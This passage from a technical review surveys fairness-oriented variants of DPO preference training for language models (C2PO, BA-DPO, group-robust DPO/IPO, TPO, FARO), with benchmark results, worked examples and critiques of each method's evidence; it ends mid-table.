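DPO brought every score closer to zero. But all three trained models leaned further towards stereotypes with the documents than the untrained models had without them, so the documents shifted the scores more than the training did. For the 7B Qwen model, methods that involved no training did better. A two-stage prompt that first replaced the social attributes with placeholders cut the score to 0.7 without documents, but hardly helped with them (23.0). Having another model summarise the documents neutrally cut the score with documents to 18.3, lower than DPO did.

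### C2PO uses counterfactuals in place of group labels

In *C2PO*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) try to make the two answers in a pair differ in the stereotype and little else. To get the chosen answer, they give GPT-4o a question and its correct answer and ask for objective reasoning that leads there. To get the rejected answer, they have GPT-4o rewrite that reasoning to reach a wrong answer by relying on a named shortcut, such as assuming that doctors are male. The method needs no record of which group anyone belongs to, but someone has to name the shortcut. The dataset's 15,388 pairs cover social stereotypes as well as shortcuts unrelated to people, such as favouring longer answers.

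C2PO also changes the loss. DPO's updates shrink once the model ranks a pair correctly, which Feng and colleagues think leaves the stereotype only partly suppressed. They score each answer by its average log probability per token, multiplied by β, without using a reference model. They also add a squared penalty that applies until the chosen answer's score exceeds the rejected answer's by a fixed margin. At their settings (β of 0.1 and a margin of 1), the penalty stops only when a typical token in the chosen answer is about 22,000 times as probable as one in the rejected answer, so it probably applies for nearly all of training.

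The bias score adds up how far each group's error rates are from the overall rates, so lower is better. Removing the penalty raised the score from 7.0 to 8.1, and removing the counterfactual step raised it to 9.8. The counterfactual pairs therefore seem to have reduced bias more than the new penalty.

On Llama 2 13B, C2PO reached 97.5% accuracy on BBQ with a bias score of 3.6, compared with 50.4% and 5.6 for DPO. On a newer 14B reasoning model the difference was smaller in accuracy (99.3% against 91.2%) but larger in bias (1.7 against 8.8). Some of the training pairs came from BBQ itself, although the test questions were different ones. Feng and colleagues also describe the test as covering only the ambiguous questions, on which a model that always declined would be perfect. (They list 49,820 test questions, more than that half contains, so the split isn't clear.)

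Two benchmarks that supplied no training pairs better show how well the effect generalises. On StereoSet, C2PO beat DPO by more than 25 points on both models, though an older variant of DPO matched C2PO on the newer model. On WinoBias, where the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about occupations, every method, including C2PO, scored between 48% and 51%.

### Training on gender also changes other attributes

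Paraschou and colleagues looked for bias spillover, where training a model on one social attribute changes its bias on another. They trained three models only on BBQ questions about gender. They turned each of 3,847 questions into two pairs, each with the correct option as the chosen answer and a different wrong option as the rejected one. They then tested the models on held-out gender questions and on questions about all the other attributes.

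Taken as a whole, the results looked like a success. Accuracy rose on every attribute in every model, by an average of 14.5 points for Mistral 7B, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Separating the two kinds of question gives a different picture for physical appearance. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| | Gender, ambiguous | Gender, disambiguated | Appearance, ambiguous | Appearance, disambiguated |
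|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +10.8 | +29.6 | −11.0 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +19.8 | +10.6 | −14.3 | +20.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.6 | +8.1 | −2.4 | +8.8 |

On questions about appearance, the models got better at using evidence but worse at declining to answer when there was none. The improvement was larger than the decline, so the decline wasn't visible in the combined score. Llama's score also fell by 5.6 points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and by 4.0 points on those about disability.

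An extra error on an ambiguous question means that the model named someone when it should have declined. These errors don't necessarily reflect a stereotype, because they could be split evenly between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers, and Paraschou and colleagues report only accuracy. But more errors allow more stereotyping. Llama's error rate on ambiguous appearance questions rose from 42% to 57%, so its Diff-Bias score could now be as high as 57%.

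The evidence is strongest for Llama, which got 113 fewer of these 788 questions right. Qwen got 19 fewer right, and its significance tests contain at least one error, a p-value of 1.611, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. The models were also trained and tested on the same kind of question, and Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate what the models learned about fairness from what they learned about answering BBQ.

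Spillover was uneven even within gender. The team had kept questions about transgender people out of the training set. Llama gained 3.9 points on the ambiguous ones, compared with 19.8 on the held-back questions about men and women.

### Ordinary preference data can widen a gap

Most preference datasets are not designed to remove bias. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) examined models trained with DPO on three general datasets meant to make them helpful and harmless. They had the models continue openings such as "Alex came out as genderfluid and", and used a classifier to label how each continuation portrayed the person. They compared the share of negative portrayals for transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people with the share for people described as men or women.

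The gap, in percentage points, depended on where DPO started:

| | Base model | Fine-tuned | DPO from base model | DPO after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

When DPO started from the base model, the gap shrank clearly in both Pythia models, barely changed in Llama 7B and more than doubled in Llama 13B. When supervised fine-tuning came first, as is usual, no model ended with a smaller gap than its base model, and three ended with a larger one. Both setups used the same preference data and β but different reference models, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model's behaviour.

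Given an opening that described a "proud bigender person", the base version of Llama 13B continued with a remark that transitioning is a slow process, while the DPO version wrote that the person was living a lie and afraid of being fired. In a sample of continuations that had turned from neutral to strongly negative, the most common themes were social rejection, hardship and sexual contexts. Some of these stories describe discrimination without endorsing it, so a text labelled negative is not always hostile. It still matters if a model writes tragic stories much more often about one group than about another.

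### DPO amplifies a bias that annotators share

Ovalle and colleagues could not measure how biased the original annotators were. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, avoided this problem by adding a bias of known size. They took 7,177 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and signed most of the answers with names such as Emily Miller or Greg Miller. The first names came from published studies of discrimination, and each suggested a gender (woman or man) and a race (white or black). Sixty simulated annotators then chose between the answers based on quality and their own preferences for certain names. On average they favoured woman-coded and black-coded names, although a third slightly disfavoured black-coded names.

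About a fifth of the pairs contained the same answer twice under different names. When only the gender of the name differed, the annotators picked the answer with the woman-coded name about 72% of the time. The reference model, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, gave woman-coded names a probability of 0.50 and black-coded names 0.52. After DPO, these probabilities rose to 0.96 and 0.99, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ended up with almost the same probabilities.

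A small β amplifies preferences, as it did in the 80/20 example. A 72% preference corresponds to an implicit reward gap of 0.95. At a β of 0.1, that gap would push the probability of choosing the woman-coded name above 99.9%, but training stopped well before that point.

Giving more weight to the worst-off group of annotators removed only 4% to 18% of the shift, because reweighting groups does little to correct a bias that most of them share.

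### How BA-DPO corrects the loss

Ferrara and colleagues' method, Bias-Adjusted DPO, assumes that an annotator judges an answer by its quality plus a personal bonus for some attribute. If annotator $k$ has a bonus of $\theta_k$ for woman-coded names, they value an answer signed Emily by $\theta_k$ more than the same answer signed Greg.

The next step is to put this into the Bradley–Terry model and replace the quality reward with DPO's implicit reward. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels as before, because the bonus is simply added to the reward. The loss for one pair becomes

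$$-\log \sigma(u + \theta_k \Delta)$$

Here $u$ is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's, as in ordinary DPO. $\Delta$ is 1 if only the chosen answer has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected answer has it, and 0 if both or neither do. If every $\theta_k$ is zero, this is the DPO loss.

The bonus changes the weight each pair gets in training. Ordinary DPO starts with a weight of 0.5 on every pair. If the bonus $\theta$ is 1, a pair in which the favoured name won starts with a weight of 0.27, since the bias already explains part of the result. A pair in which the favoured name lost gets 0.73, and a pair with the same kind of name on both sides keeps 0.5. When two identical answers carry different names, a bonus of 1 means that the favoured name wins 73% of the time. The total push towards it is then 0.73 × 0.27, which equals the total push away from it, 0.27 × 0.73,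 so the policy learns nothing about names. Under ordinary DPO, the push towards the favoured name would be 2.7 times as strong as the push away from it.

Training adjusts $\theta$ together with the model, so developers don't need to know its value in advance. $\theta$ starts at zero and has a much higher learning rate than the model, so that it can absorb the bias before the model does. After training, developers discard $\theta$ and keep the model.

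BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift DPO caused. For the 8B Llama model, the probability of a woman-coded name ended at 0.49 and that of a black-coded name at about 0.55. A separate reward model rated BA-DPO's answers about as highly as DPO's with the signatures removed.

The method needs little information about annotators. The simplest version uses one $\theta$ per attribute for everybody, so it works on datasets that do not record who made each choice. A fuller version learns a shared average plus an individual deviation, which requires an identifier for each annotator but not their gender, race or any other group. The two versions produced nearly the same policy, which makes sense because the policy is given no information about who is judging and can only learn what the annotators have in common. The individual figures are still useful for finding out which annotators are biased, and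 Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating them as personal data.

Developers do have to declare the attribute, and a program must be able to detect it in each answer. When the team declared only gender, the probability of a black-coded name stayed at 0.99, and BA-DPO removed only 28% of the gender shift. The policy had moved towards names that were both black-coded and woman-coded, so the undeclared racial bias reintroduced gender bias.

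### Choices alone cannot show what counts as bias

If developers add 1 to the reward of every answer with a given attribute and subtract 1 from the bonus each annotator gives that attribute, the predicted choices stay the same. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the data can therefore show how biased annotators are relative to one another, but not whether the preference they share is a bias or a sign of quality. This is easy to judge for names in a signature, harder for length, since the longer answer is sometimes better, and harder still for a dialect or a religious viewpoint.

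By default, BA-DPO leaves the attribute about as common as it was in the reference model, so any bias already there remains. Developers can instead set a target for how common it should be. In one experiment, the team further trained the finished 0.5B DPO model on its own answers, without annotators, swapping the names and adding a fixed correction to the loss. The probability of woman-coded names fell from 0.96 to 0.50, and that of black-coded names fell from 0.99 to 0.47.

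These figures are probabilities over a list of 89 names. What users see can differ, so a developer who wants balanced output has to measure the output itself. In one run with balanced probabilities, 69% of the signatures the model wrote still had names that were both black-coded and woman-coded, because the usual way of generating text concentrates on a few likely names.

The only test with real annotators concerned length and formatting. DPO training on choices by 227 people made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer, and BA-DPO removed about half of the increase. Ferrara and colleagues knew of no public dataset with identified annotators in which the answers contain a marker of gender or race, so nobody has yet shown that BA-DPO removes social bias introduced by real annotators.

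### What curated pairs can guarantee

When training succeeds on a debiasing pair, the odds of the neutral answer against the stereotyped one are higher than in the reference model, but the stereotyped answer can still be more likely. Suppose the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to write the stereotyped answer, and training improves the neutral answer's odds by a factor of 58. With β at 0.1, the implicit reward gives the neutral answer a 60% probability of being preferred, so the pair counts as correctly ranked even though the model is still about 17 times as likely to write the stereotyped answer.

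The loss also compares only the two answers in the pair. A model can lower the loss by making the stereotyped answer less likely without making the neutral one more likely. The lost probability can go to a third answer that appears in no pair, such as the same stereotype in more polite words. More varied pairs reduce this risk, but no finite set covers every wording, attribute and document that a model will be given. To look for such failures, developers have to test free text as well as multiple-choice questions, and score each attribute and kind of question separately.

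Curated pairs also don't guarantee preference fairness. Some readers would prefer the answer about Christian values that Allam's dataset marks as rejected, and because the dataset doesn't record their choices, no one can use it to work out how much they lose.

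## How can the worst-off group be protected inside the DPO loss?

Developers can protect a badly served group inside the DPO loss by giving its preference pairs more weight, if they know which group each choice came from. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss, which can be low even when the loss for a small group is high. *A-IPO* (2025) illustrates this with a case where a small fraction of the data has a high loss. For example, if 5% of the pairs have a loss of 2 and the rest have a loss of 0.3, the average is 0.385. That is well below the 0.69 of an untrained policy, even though training has made the policy worse at ranking the 5%.

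GR-DPO, from Ramesh and colleagues, instead minimises the loss of whichever group's loss is currently highest. It adapts group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues had applied to computer vision. Group DRO trains a model to perform well on any mixture of the groups, including the one in the dataset. For any policy, the mixture with the highest loss consists entirely of the worst-off group, so performing well on every mixture requires lowering that group's loss.

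The groups can be topics or tasks, such as mathematics and chemistry, as well as groups of people. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), which is about answering questions on EU financial regulation, describes the same objective.

### Group labels and the worst-group objective

Ramesh and colleagues begin by adding the group's name to the prompt, so that the policy's answer can depend on the group. The same question can then appear once for each group, with a different preferred answer each time. Each group has its own hidden reward, and the Bradley–Terry model describes the choices within a group.

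If $D_g$ contains the pairs from group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_g \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g) \;=\; \min_\pi \max_\alpha \sum_g \alpha_g\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

The group weights $\alpha_g$ can't be negative and must add up to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average is never higher than its largest term, and putting all the weight on the worst group makes the average equal to that term. The right-hand side is easier to train on because the weights can shift gradually instead of jumping from one group to another.

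It also describes a game in which one player adjusts the policy to lower the weighted loss and the other adjusts the weights to raise it. This requires no reward model, whereas MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, fits one for each group.

### What happens in one training step

Suppose the dataset has $N$ pairs, of which $N_g$ come from group $g$. Each step of the algorithm goes as follows:

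1. Pick a group at random, with probability $N_g/N$, and draw one of its pairs.
2. Calculate the DPO loss $\ell$ for that pair, using the current policy.
3. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_\alpha N \ell / N_g)$, where $\eta_\alpha$ is a step size.
4. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Update the policy to reduce $\ell$, multiplying the usual DPO update by $N\alpha_g/N_g$. If the parameters leave their permitted range, move them back to its edge.

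The loss here is $-\log\sigma$, as in ordinary DPO. Ramesh and colleagues leave out the minus sign when they state the algorithm, although their convergence proof includes it. Without the minus sign, the weights would move towards the groups with the lowest losses.

The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for group size. If one group supplies 900 pairs and another supplies 100, the algorithm draws from the smaller group about once in ten steps, but the factor multiplies the effect of each draw by ten. On average, a group's weight therefore grows according to its loss, regardless of how many pairs it supplied.

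In a simplified version that uses every pair at once, suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each and have average losses of 0.4 and 0.9, with a step size of 0.5. The first weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.2 ≈ 0.611 and the second 0.5 × e^0.45 ≈ 0.784. After rescaling to sum to 1, they are about 0.44 and 0.56. If the losses stayed the same, the second group would have 92% of the weight after ten updates.

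In practice the losses change, because the policy now learns more from the second group. The weights stop changing once the two losses are equal. Because they depend on accumulated losses, a group that did badly early in training keeps its extra weight after catching up, and that extra weight shrinks only if the group's loss falls below the other group's.

GR-IPO applies the same group weights to IPO's squared loss. When only the last layer is trained, a formula gives the best parameters for any fixed group weights, so the policy update in each step needs no gradient descent.

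### The convergence guarantee covers only simple training

Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss approaches its minimum during training, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. Halving the error takes about four times as many steps. The proof requires a convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl, so going downhill always leads to the lowest point. The DPO loss is convex when developers train only the last layer of the model, but generally not when they also train deeper layers. The proof also covers only the average of the parameters over the whole run, whereas the algorithm returns the final ones.

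Small groups slow training. Their rare draws with large multipliers make it noisy, so the bound on the error grows with the square root of $N/N_{\min}$, where $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. Ramesh and colleagues also analyse a version that picks every group equally often, which replaces $N/N_{\min}$ with the number of groups. For the five countries in their main experiment, this would lower the value under the square root from 8.2 to 5. They still chose to sample in proportion to size because they found it more numerically stable.

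### Labelled policies can give each group its own answer

A policy that sees the group's name can give each group of readers the summary length it prefers, which removes most of the conflict that makes preference fairness difficult. A worst-group goal can be added to RLHF when fitting the reward or when training the policy. Ramesh and colleagues prove that adding it only when training the policy leads to the same best policy as ordinary RLHF. Each group's prompts are separate inputs, so the policy can do its best for one group without doing worse for another.

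They therefore put the goal into the reward-fitting step, which in DPO means the loss. But similar reasoning applies there. If a policy could assign any probabilities to the responses for each labelled prompt, ordinary DPO would already minimise every group's loss, and reweighting the groups could not lower the highest loss. The weights matter because real policies use the same parameters for all groups, are trained on limited data and are stopped early. When prompts are labelled, GR-DPO mainly evens out how well the policy learns each group's preferences.

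Many applications need one answer for everybody. A news app may publish a single summary of each story, and a chatbot often has no record of which group its user belongs to. Developers can leave group labels out of the prompts and still use them to set the weights during training. All groups then share one policy, so their preferences compete.

In the 80/20 example, most people mildly prefer answer 1, and a fifth strongly prefer answer 2. Moving the shared policy towards either answer raises the loss of the group that prefers the other above its starting value of 0.69. The worst-group objective minimises the higher of the two losses, so the best policy under it is the one that doesn't move at all. If the reference model gives each answer a probability of one half, training leaves both at one half, whereas ordinary DPO gave answer 1 about 97% of the time.

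The same thing happens whenever two groups tend to prefer opposite responses in a single pair, whatever the groups' sizes and however strong their preferences. The weights settle at about 0.68 for the majority and 0.32 for the minority, where the two groups' effects on the policy cancel out. The objective reaches this result, which some people would call a fair compromise, without comparing how much each group stands to gain or lose. It would leave the policy at the reference model's probabilities even if those heavily favoured one group.

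Group labels can also bias the content of answers. A policy trained to answer differently for Egyptians and Nigerians may learn to respond as if everyone of the same nationality thought alike.

### The synthetic tests are mostly about learning difficulty

Ramesh and colleagues first tested their methods on a small artificial problem with two groups, eight possible answers and 300 preference pairs, averaging the results over 20 random seeds. They compared GR-DPO and GR-IPO with ordinary DPO and IPO, and with importance weighting, a simpler correction that weights each pair in inverse proportion to its group's size. They measured the highest group loss on held-out pairs and the highest reward error, which is the reward a group loses when the policy's favourite answer is not the group's own.

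| Group sizes | Answers compared | Group-robust methods against importance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | Chosen the same way for both groups | Slightly better |
| Equal | Very different for one group, similar for the other | Better, since importance weighting changes nothing |
| 20% and 80% | Very different for one group, similar for the other | Clearly better |

When a group compares similar answers, its preferences are harder to learn because the answers are difficult to tell apart. Importance weighting doesn't correct for this because it is based only on the number of pairs. The adaptive weights depend on the loss, so they respond to both too few pairs and similar answers.

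In these main tests, however, the groups do not disagree, because under the formulas in the appendix each answer has the same reward in both groups. The groups differ in how their label enters the policy's calculations, so no single set of parameters can fit both perfectly. The recorded choices also contain no noise, because the answer with the higher reward is always recorded as preferred.

An additional test in the appendix comes closer to a real conflict, because the two groups value the answers differently and the policy can't distinguish between them. When the groups differed only in size, GR-IPO did no better than importance weighting, and GR-DPO did slightly better. When one group was also harder to learn from, GR-DPO had the smallest worst-group reward error of all the methods. GR-IPO reduced the worst-group loss but had a larger reward error than ordinary IPO, which Ramesh and colleagues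 attribute to overfitting. So adaptive weights can help a shared policy, but the benefit depends on which loss they multiply, and the evidence comes from a toy problem.

### Opinions from five countries

For their test on a language model, Ramesh and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,554 survey questions with the percentage of people in each country who chose each option. They took between 309 and 712 questions from each of five countries:

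| Nigeria | Egypt | India | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 572 | 570 | 376 | 309 | 712 |

Each prompt asked for the opinion of people in a particular country and listed the options, and the model answered with a single letter. The chosen answer was the country's most popular option, and the rejected answer was another option picked at random. The team fine-tuned Google's small Gemma 2B model on the most popular options, then trained it with either IPO or GR-IPO. They did not run GR-DPO or importance weighting on this data.

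Averaged over five seeds, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than IPO, ranked more of the worst group's pairs correctly, and narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups. Ramesh and colleagues give these results only as plots. The worst-group losses appear to lie between about 1,600 and 2,000, and the scale for worst-group accuracy has marks only at 70% and 75%, which suggests a gain of a few percentage points. They tested on a tenth of the questions, about 31 for China and 71 for Japan, so a five-point gain for Japan would be three or four questions.

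The losses are large because β was 0.01, which puts IPO's target at 50. An untrained model therefore has a loss of 50², or 2,500. A loss of 1,600 corresponds to missing the target by about 40, so even the better method stopped far short of it, although it ranked most pairs correctly.

The second and fifth groups did worst, and the algorithm increased their weights. These were Egypt and Japan, if the groups are numbered in the order Ramesh and colleagues list the countries. Japan supplied more questions than any other country, so a shortage of data does not explain its result. Importance weighting would have made that result worse by giving each Japanese pair less influence. Both groups were already behind before preference training began. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the base model handled these countries' answers poorly, and that GR-IPO partly compensated for this.

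GR-IPO and IPO differed in more than the group weights. The team tuned each method separately and ended up with a learning rate twice as high for GR-IPO. They also lowered IPO's learning rate when the average loss stopped improving, and GR-IPO's when the worst-group loss stopped improving. These are reasonable ways to get the best out of each method, but they make it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the weights. The team also trained adapters in every layer of the model, so the convergence guarantee does not apply.

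Treating a country's most popular option as the right answer also leaves out everyone there who disagrees. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) measured this on the same survey collection by comparing the distribution of opinions a model expresses with the distribution in the country. For Pythia 2.8B and opinions in the United States, the distance (the Jensen–Shannon measure, which is zero for a perfect match) was 0.12 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.35 after DPO. With a method designed to reproduce the whole distribution, it was 0.07. In one example, the model trained with DPO favoured a belief that accounted for 56% of the preferences in the data. GR-IPO's weights can't correct this, because they act between countries and the training pairs leave out minority opinions within each country.

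### A low worst-group loss does not guarantee good service

The worst-group objective treats a high loss as a sign of neglect, but some groups have high losses because their members' choices are hard to predict. In the 80/20 example, majority members pick answer 1 only 73% of the time. Even a policy that predicted this rate perfectly would have a loss of 0.58 on their pairs. Minority members almost always pick answer 2, so their loss can fall to about 0.02.

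Suppose a labelled policy has reduced the majority's loss to 0.58. The worst-group loss can't go any lower, and it stays the same for any minority loss up to 0.58. At a minority loss of 0.58, the implicit reward favours answer 2 by only 0.24, although the minority's true reward gap is 6. If β is 0.1 and the reference model gives answer 2 once in a hundred times, the policy would give the minority its preferred answer about 10% of the time. A policy that had learned the true gap would do so almost every time. Both policies have the same worst-group loss, and the algorithm keeps shifting weight towards the majority, whose loss it can no longer reduce.

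This matters most for groups with strong and consistent preferences, because their losses fall quickly and the algorithm then gives them little weight. Developers who use GR-DPO therefore need to measure separately how well the model serves each group, for example by collecting ratings from its members.

Ramesh and colleagues note that their methods have no significant advantage when the groups are equally large and equally hard to learn from. They also offer a mixed objective that combines the worst-group loss with the average loss, because protecting one group can worsen results for others.

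### TPO prepares for other changes as well

GR-DPO assumes that the pairs from each group reliably represent that group. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) drops this assumption and prepares the policy for three kinds of change between training and use. The mix of groups may change, people may word their prompts differently, and their preferences may not match the recorded choices.

TPO handles the mix of groups with adaptive weights like those in GR-DPO, but limits how far the weights can move from the groups' shares of the training data. It handles wording by slightly altering each prompt's numerical representation in the direction that raises the loss most, then training the policy on the altered version.

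For the preferences, it assumes that a fraction $\rho$ of the recorded choices could have gone the other way. If $m$ is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's, reversing a choice raises the loss by exactly $m$. The worst case for a pair is therefore

$$-\log\sigma(m) + \rho \max(m, 0)$$

Making $m$ larger always lowers the ordinary DPO loss. With the extra term, the best value of $m$ is $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. If $\rho$ is 0.1, this is about 2.2, where the policy implies a 90% chance that people prefer the chosen answer. If $\rho$ is 0.5 or more, the best value is zero, because the recorded choices no longer show which answer people prefer. TPO thus prevents the gaps from growing without limit, which IPO was also designed to do. Developers can set a different $\rho$ for each group.

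Jian and Yang tested the method on short texts about emotions. They trained on six groups that supplied between 3% and 40% of the pairs, and then tested on all six in equal numbers. The table shows accuracy for the worst group, in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs:

| | DPO | TPO with group weights only | Full TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 76.2 ± 0.9 | 76.8 ± 1.4 | 81.7 ± 0.6 |
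| Llama 3.2 1B | 83.4 ± 1.9 | 83.4 ± 2.1 | 83.5 ± 1.1 |

Full TPO clearly helped the Qwen model, but the group weights alone made no measurable difference to either model. Most of Qwen's improvement seems to come from the altered prompts, which alone raised its worst-group accuracy to 80.4%. On larger models with 3 billion parameters, full TPO raised worst-group accuracy by 3.9 points for Qwen and 6.2 for Llama.

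The test may have been unfavourable to group weights. Jian and Yang tried limits that let at most 20% of the total weight move between groups, but going from the training shares to equal shares would require moving about 32%. They also chose their settings by average accuracy, which doesn't reward improvements for a small group. The weights added only about 3.5 minutes to the training of the Llama model on a larger dataset, compared with about 15 minutes for full TPO.

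The test measures how well a policy performs on rare kinds of text, which is again a matter of learning difficulty, not of preference fairness between people. A program formed the six groups by clustering similar texts, and a classifier chose the winning answers by how much fear and anger they expressed, using the same formula for every group.

Jian and Yang also prove a bound on how far the trained parameters can be from the ideal ones, under assumptions that include a simple policy like the one in Ramesh and colleagues' proof. The size of the smallest group determines how fast the bound shrinks, and halving the bound takes roughly sixteen times as many pairs from that group. Changing the weights makes a small group's pairs count for more, but it doesn't add new data about that group's preferences.

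## Can equal treatment be written into DPO as a constraint?

Developers can write equal treatment into DPO as a constraint by adding a penalty that grows when the model treats groups differently. The formula exists, but nobody seems to have published a test of it. GR-DPO's weights shift training towards the group with the highest loss, but they don't limit how much the groups can differ. A parity constraint sets that limit in advance by requiring some average to be nearly equal across groups.

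*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) develops equal-treatment constraints for reward models and extends them to DPO. The method, FARO, labels each preference pair with a sensitive attribute, which should not affect the result, and an unrestricted attribute, which may. In the paper's example, an educational chatbot can adapt its advice to a student's age (unrestricted) but not to their gender (sensitive).

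The labels can describe the person using the model or the people in the prompt, as in a question about whether Alice or Bob is better at maths. FARO could therefore target either preference fairness or content bias.

### FARO defines parity as equal agreement with annotators

Let $p$ be the model's probability that the chosen answer in a pair beats the rejected one, and let $q_i$ be the average of $p$ over the pairs from group $i$. Demographic parity requires

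$$|q_i - q_j| \le \gamma \quad \text{for every two groups } i \text{ and } j$$

where developers choose the tolerance $\gamma$. The other two definitions compare the same average within parts of the data:

| | What must be nearly equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The average of $p$ over all pairs |
| Equalised odds | The average of $p$ over the pairs the model ranks correctly and, separately, over those it ranks wrongly |
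| Counterfactual fairness | The average of $p$ within each level of the unrestricted attribute, such as each age band |

These names come from research on classifiers, where they mean something different. Demographic parity normally requires a classifier to make each prediction equally often in every group (*Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, 2025). For example, a bank would have to approve the same share of loan applications from men and women, whether or not the decisions were right. In FARO, the "prediction" is that the model agrees with the annotator, so demographic parity comes close to equal accuracy across groups.

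Equalised odds normally compares cases with the same true outcome. An earlier draft of *Fairness-Aware Reward Optimization* did this, using the human choice as the outcome. But in this data the human choice is always the chosen answer, so every pair has the same outcome and equalised odds becomes identical to demographic parity. The 2026 version instead separates pairs by whether the model ranks them correctly, which allows a model to satisfy equalised odds while being much less accurate for one group. Suppose $p$ averages 0.8 on correctly ranked pairs and 0.3 on the rest, in both groups. Equalised odds then holds exactly, even if the model ranks 90% of one group's pairs correctly and only 50% of the other's.

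Counterfactual fairness usually concerns a single individual. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) applies it to language models using pairs of prompts that differ only in demographic information. FARO instead compares different people who share an unrestricted attribute. The earlier draft also calls this "conditional fairness", which is more accurate.

### How training enforces the limit

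Gradient descent can't equalise the share of pairs a model ranks correctly, the obvious target, because that share stays constant until a pair flips. FARO instead uses the average of $p$, which changes smoothly. The gap between groups in average $p$ can be smaller than the gap in correct rankings, although Choi and colleagues say it never is. If $p$ is 0.51 for every pair in one group and 0.49 for every pair in another, the gap in average $p$ is only 0.02, but the model ranks all of the first group's pairs correctly and none of the second's.

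Comparing every group with every other quickly becomes computationally demanding. Three genders and three kinds of employment status make nine combined groups and 36 comparisons. FARO compares each group only with one reference group, which takes eight comparisons but gives a looser guarantee. If every group is within 0.05 of the reference group, two other groups can still differ by 0.10.

Training then becomes a game between the model and a set of penalty weights, $\lambda$:

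$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda^\top C(\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual preference loss and $C$ lists how far the model exceeds each limit. The game proceeds in rounds:

1. Set all the penalty weights to zero, so that the first round is ordinary training.
2. Train the model until the loss plus the penalty almost stops falling.
3. Raise the weight of each limit the model breaks and lower the weight of each limit it meets, keeping every weight between zero and a maximum.
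4. Repeat with the new weights. At the end, average the model's parameters over all the rounds.

Choi and colleagues give a proof that the averaged reward model meets the limits, up to an error that shrinks with more rounds and with more data from the smallest group. The proof relies on convexity, as the guarantee for GR-DPO does. But a difference between two averages of logistic curves generally isn't convex, even when developers train only the last layer. The algorithm also starts each round from random parameters, and averaging neural networks with different starting points usually produces a poor network. The earlier draft let developers keep the model from the best round instead.

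### The DPO version uses the implicit reward

For DPO, Choi and colleagues replace the reward model's scores with implicit rewards. If $u$ is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's, the average for group $i$ and the full loss are

$$q_i(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\sigma(u) \mid \text{group } i], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{FARO-DPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda^\top C(\pi_\theta)$$

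Suppose a dataset has two pairs from men, with $u$ at 2 and 1, and two from women, with $u$ at 0.5 and −0.5. Then $\sigma(u)$ is 0.88 and 0.73 for the men, an average of 0.81, and 0.62 and 0.38 for the women, an average of 0.50. The parity gap is 0.31, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.05 by 0.26. With a penalty weight of 2, this adds 0.51 to an average DPO loss of 0.47.

Training can shrink the penalty by raising the women's average or by lowering the men's. At this weight, the penalty is stronger than the ordinary DPO update on the men's pairs, so training would start to undo what the model had learned from them.

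Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so $u$ is zero for every pair and $\sigma(u)$ is 0.5 for every group. The policy therefore satisfies demographic parity perfectly before it has learned anything, and only the DPO loss moves it away from that point.

### Equal agreement is not equal service

Parity can penalise a model for learning a group's preferences well. In the 80/20 example, suppose a policy sees group labels and has learned exactly how often each group picks each answer. Its average agreement is 0.995 with the minority's choices but only 0.61 (0.73² + 0.27²) with the majority's, because the majority's choices are partly random. The parity gap is 0.39, although the policy has nothing left to learn about either group.

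More training can't close this gap. Even a policy with complete confidence in answer 1 would match only 73% of the majority's choices, so exact parity requires the policy to have lower confidence about what the minority prefers.

If the policy doesn't see group labels, both groups share one set of probabilities. Exact parity on this pair then leaves the policy unchanged from the reference model, as the worst-group objective did, so the groups are treated equally in the sense that neither influences the policy.

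Like the DPO loss, the constraint is computed only on the response pairs in the preference data. A model can therefore satisfy it and still generate stereotypes, or answers that one group finds much less useful than another does.

### The experiments tested reward models

Choi and colleagues trained their reward models on PRISM, a preference dataset that groups its pairs by sociodemographic attributes. They started from three small instruction-tuned models and used the trained reward models to pick among the options on the BBQ bias benchmark. These are the bias scores on ambiguous questions, where zero is best, with accuracy in brackets:

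| | Original model | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
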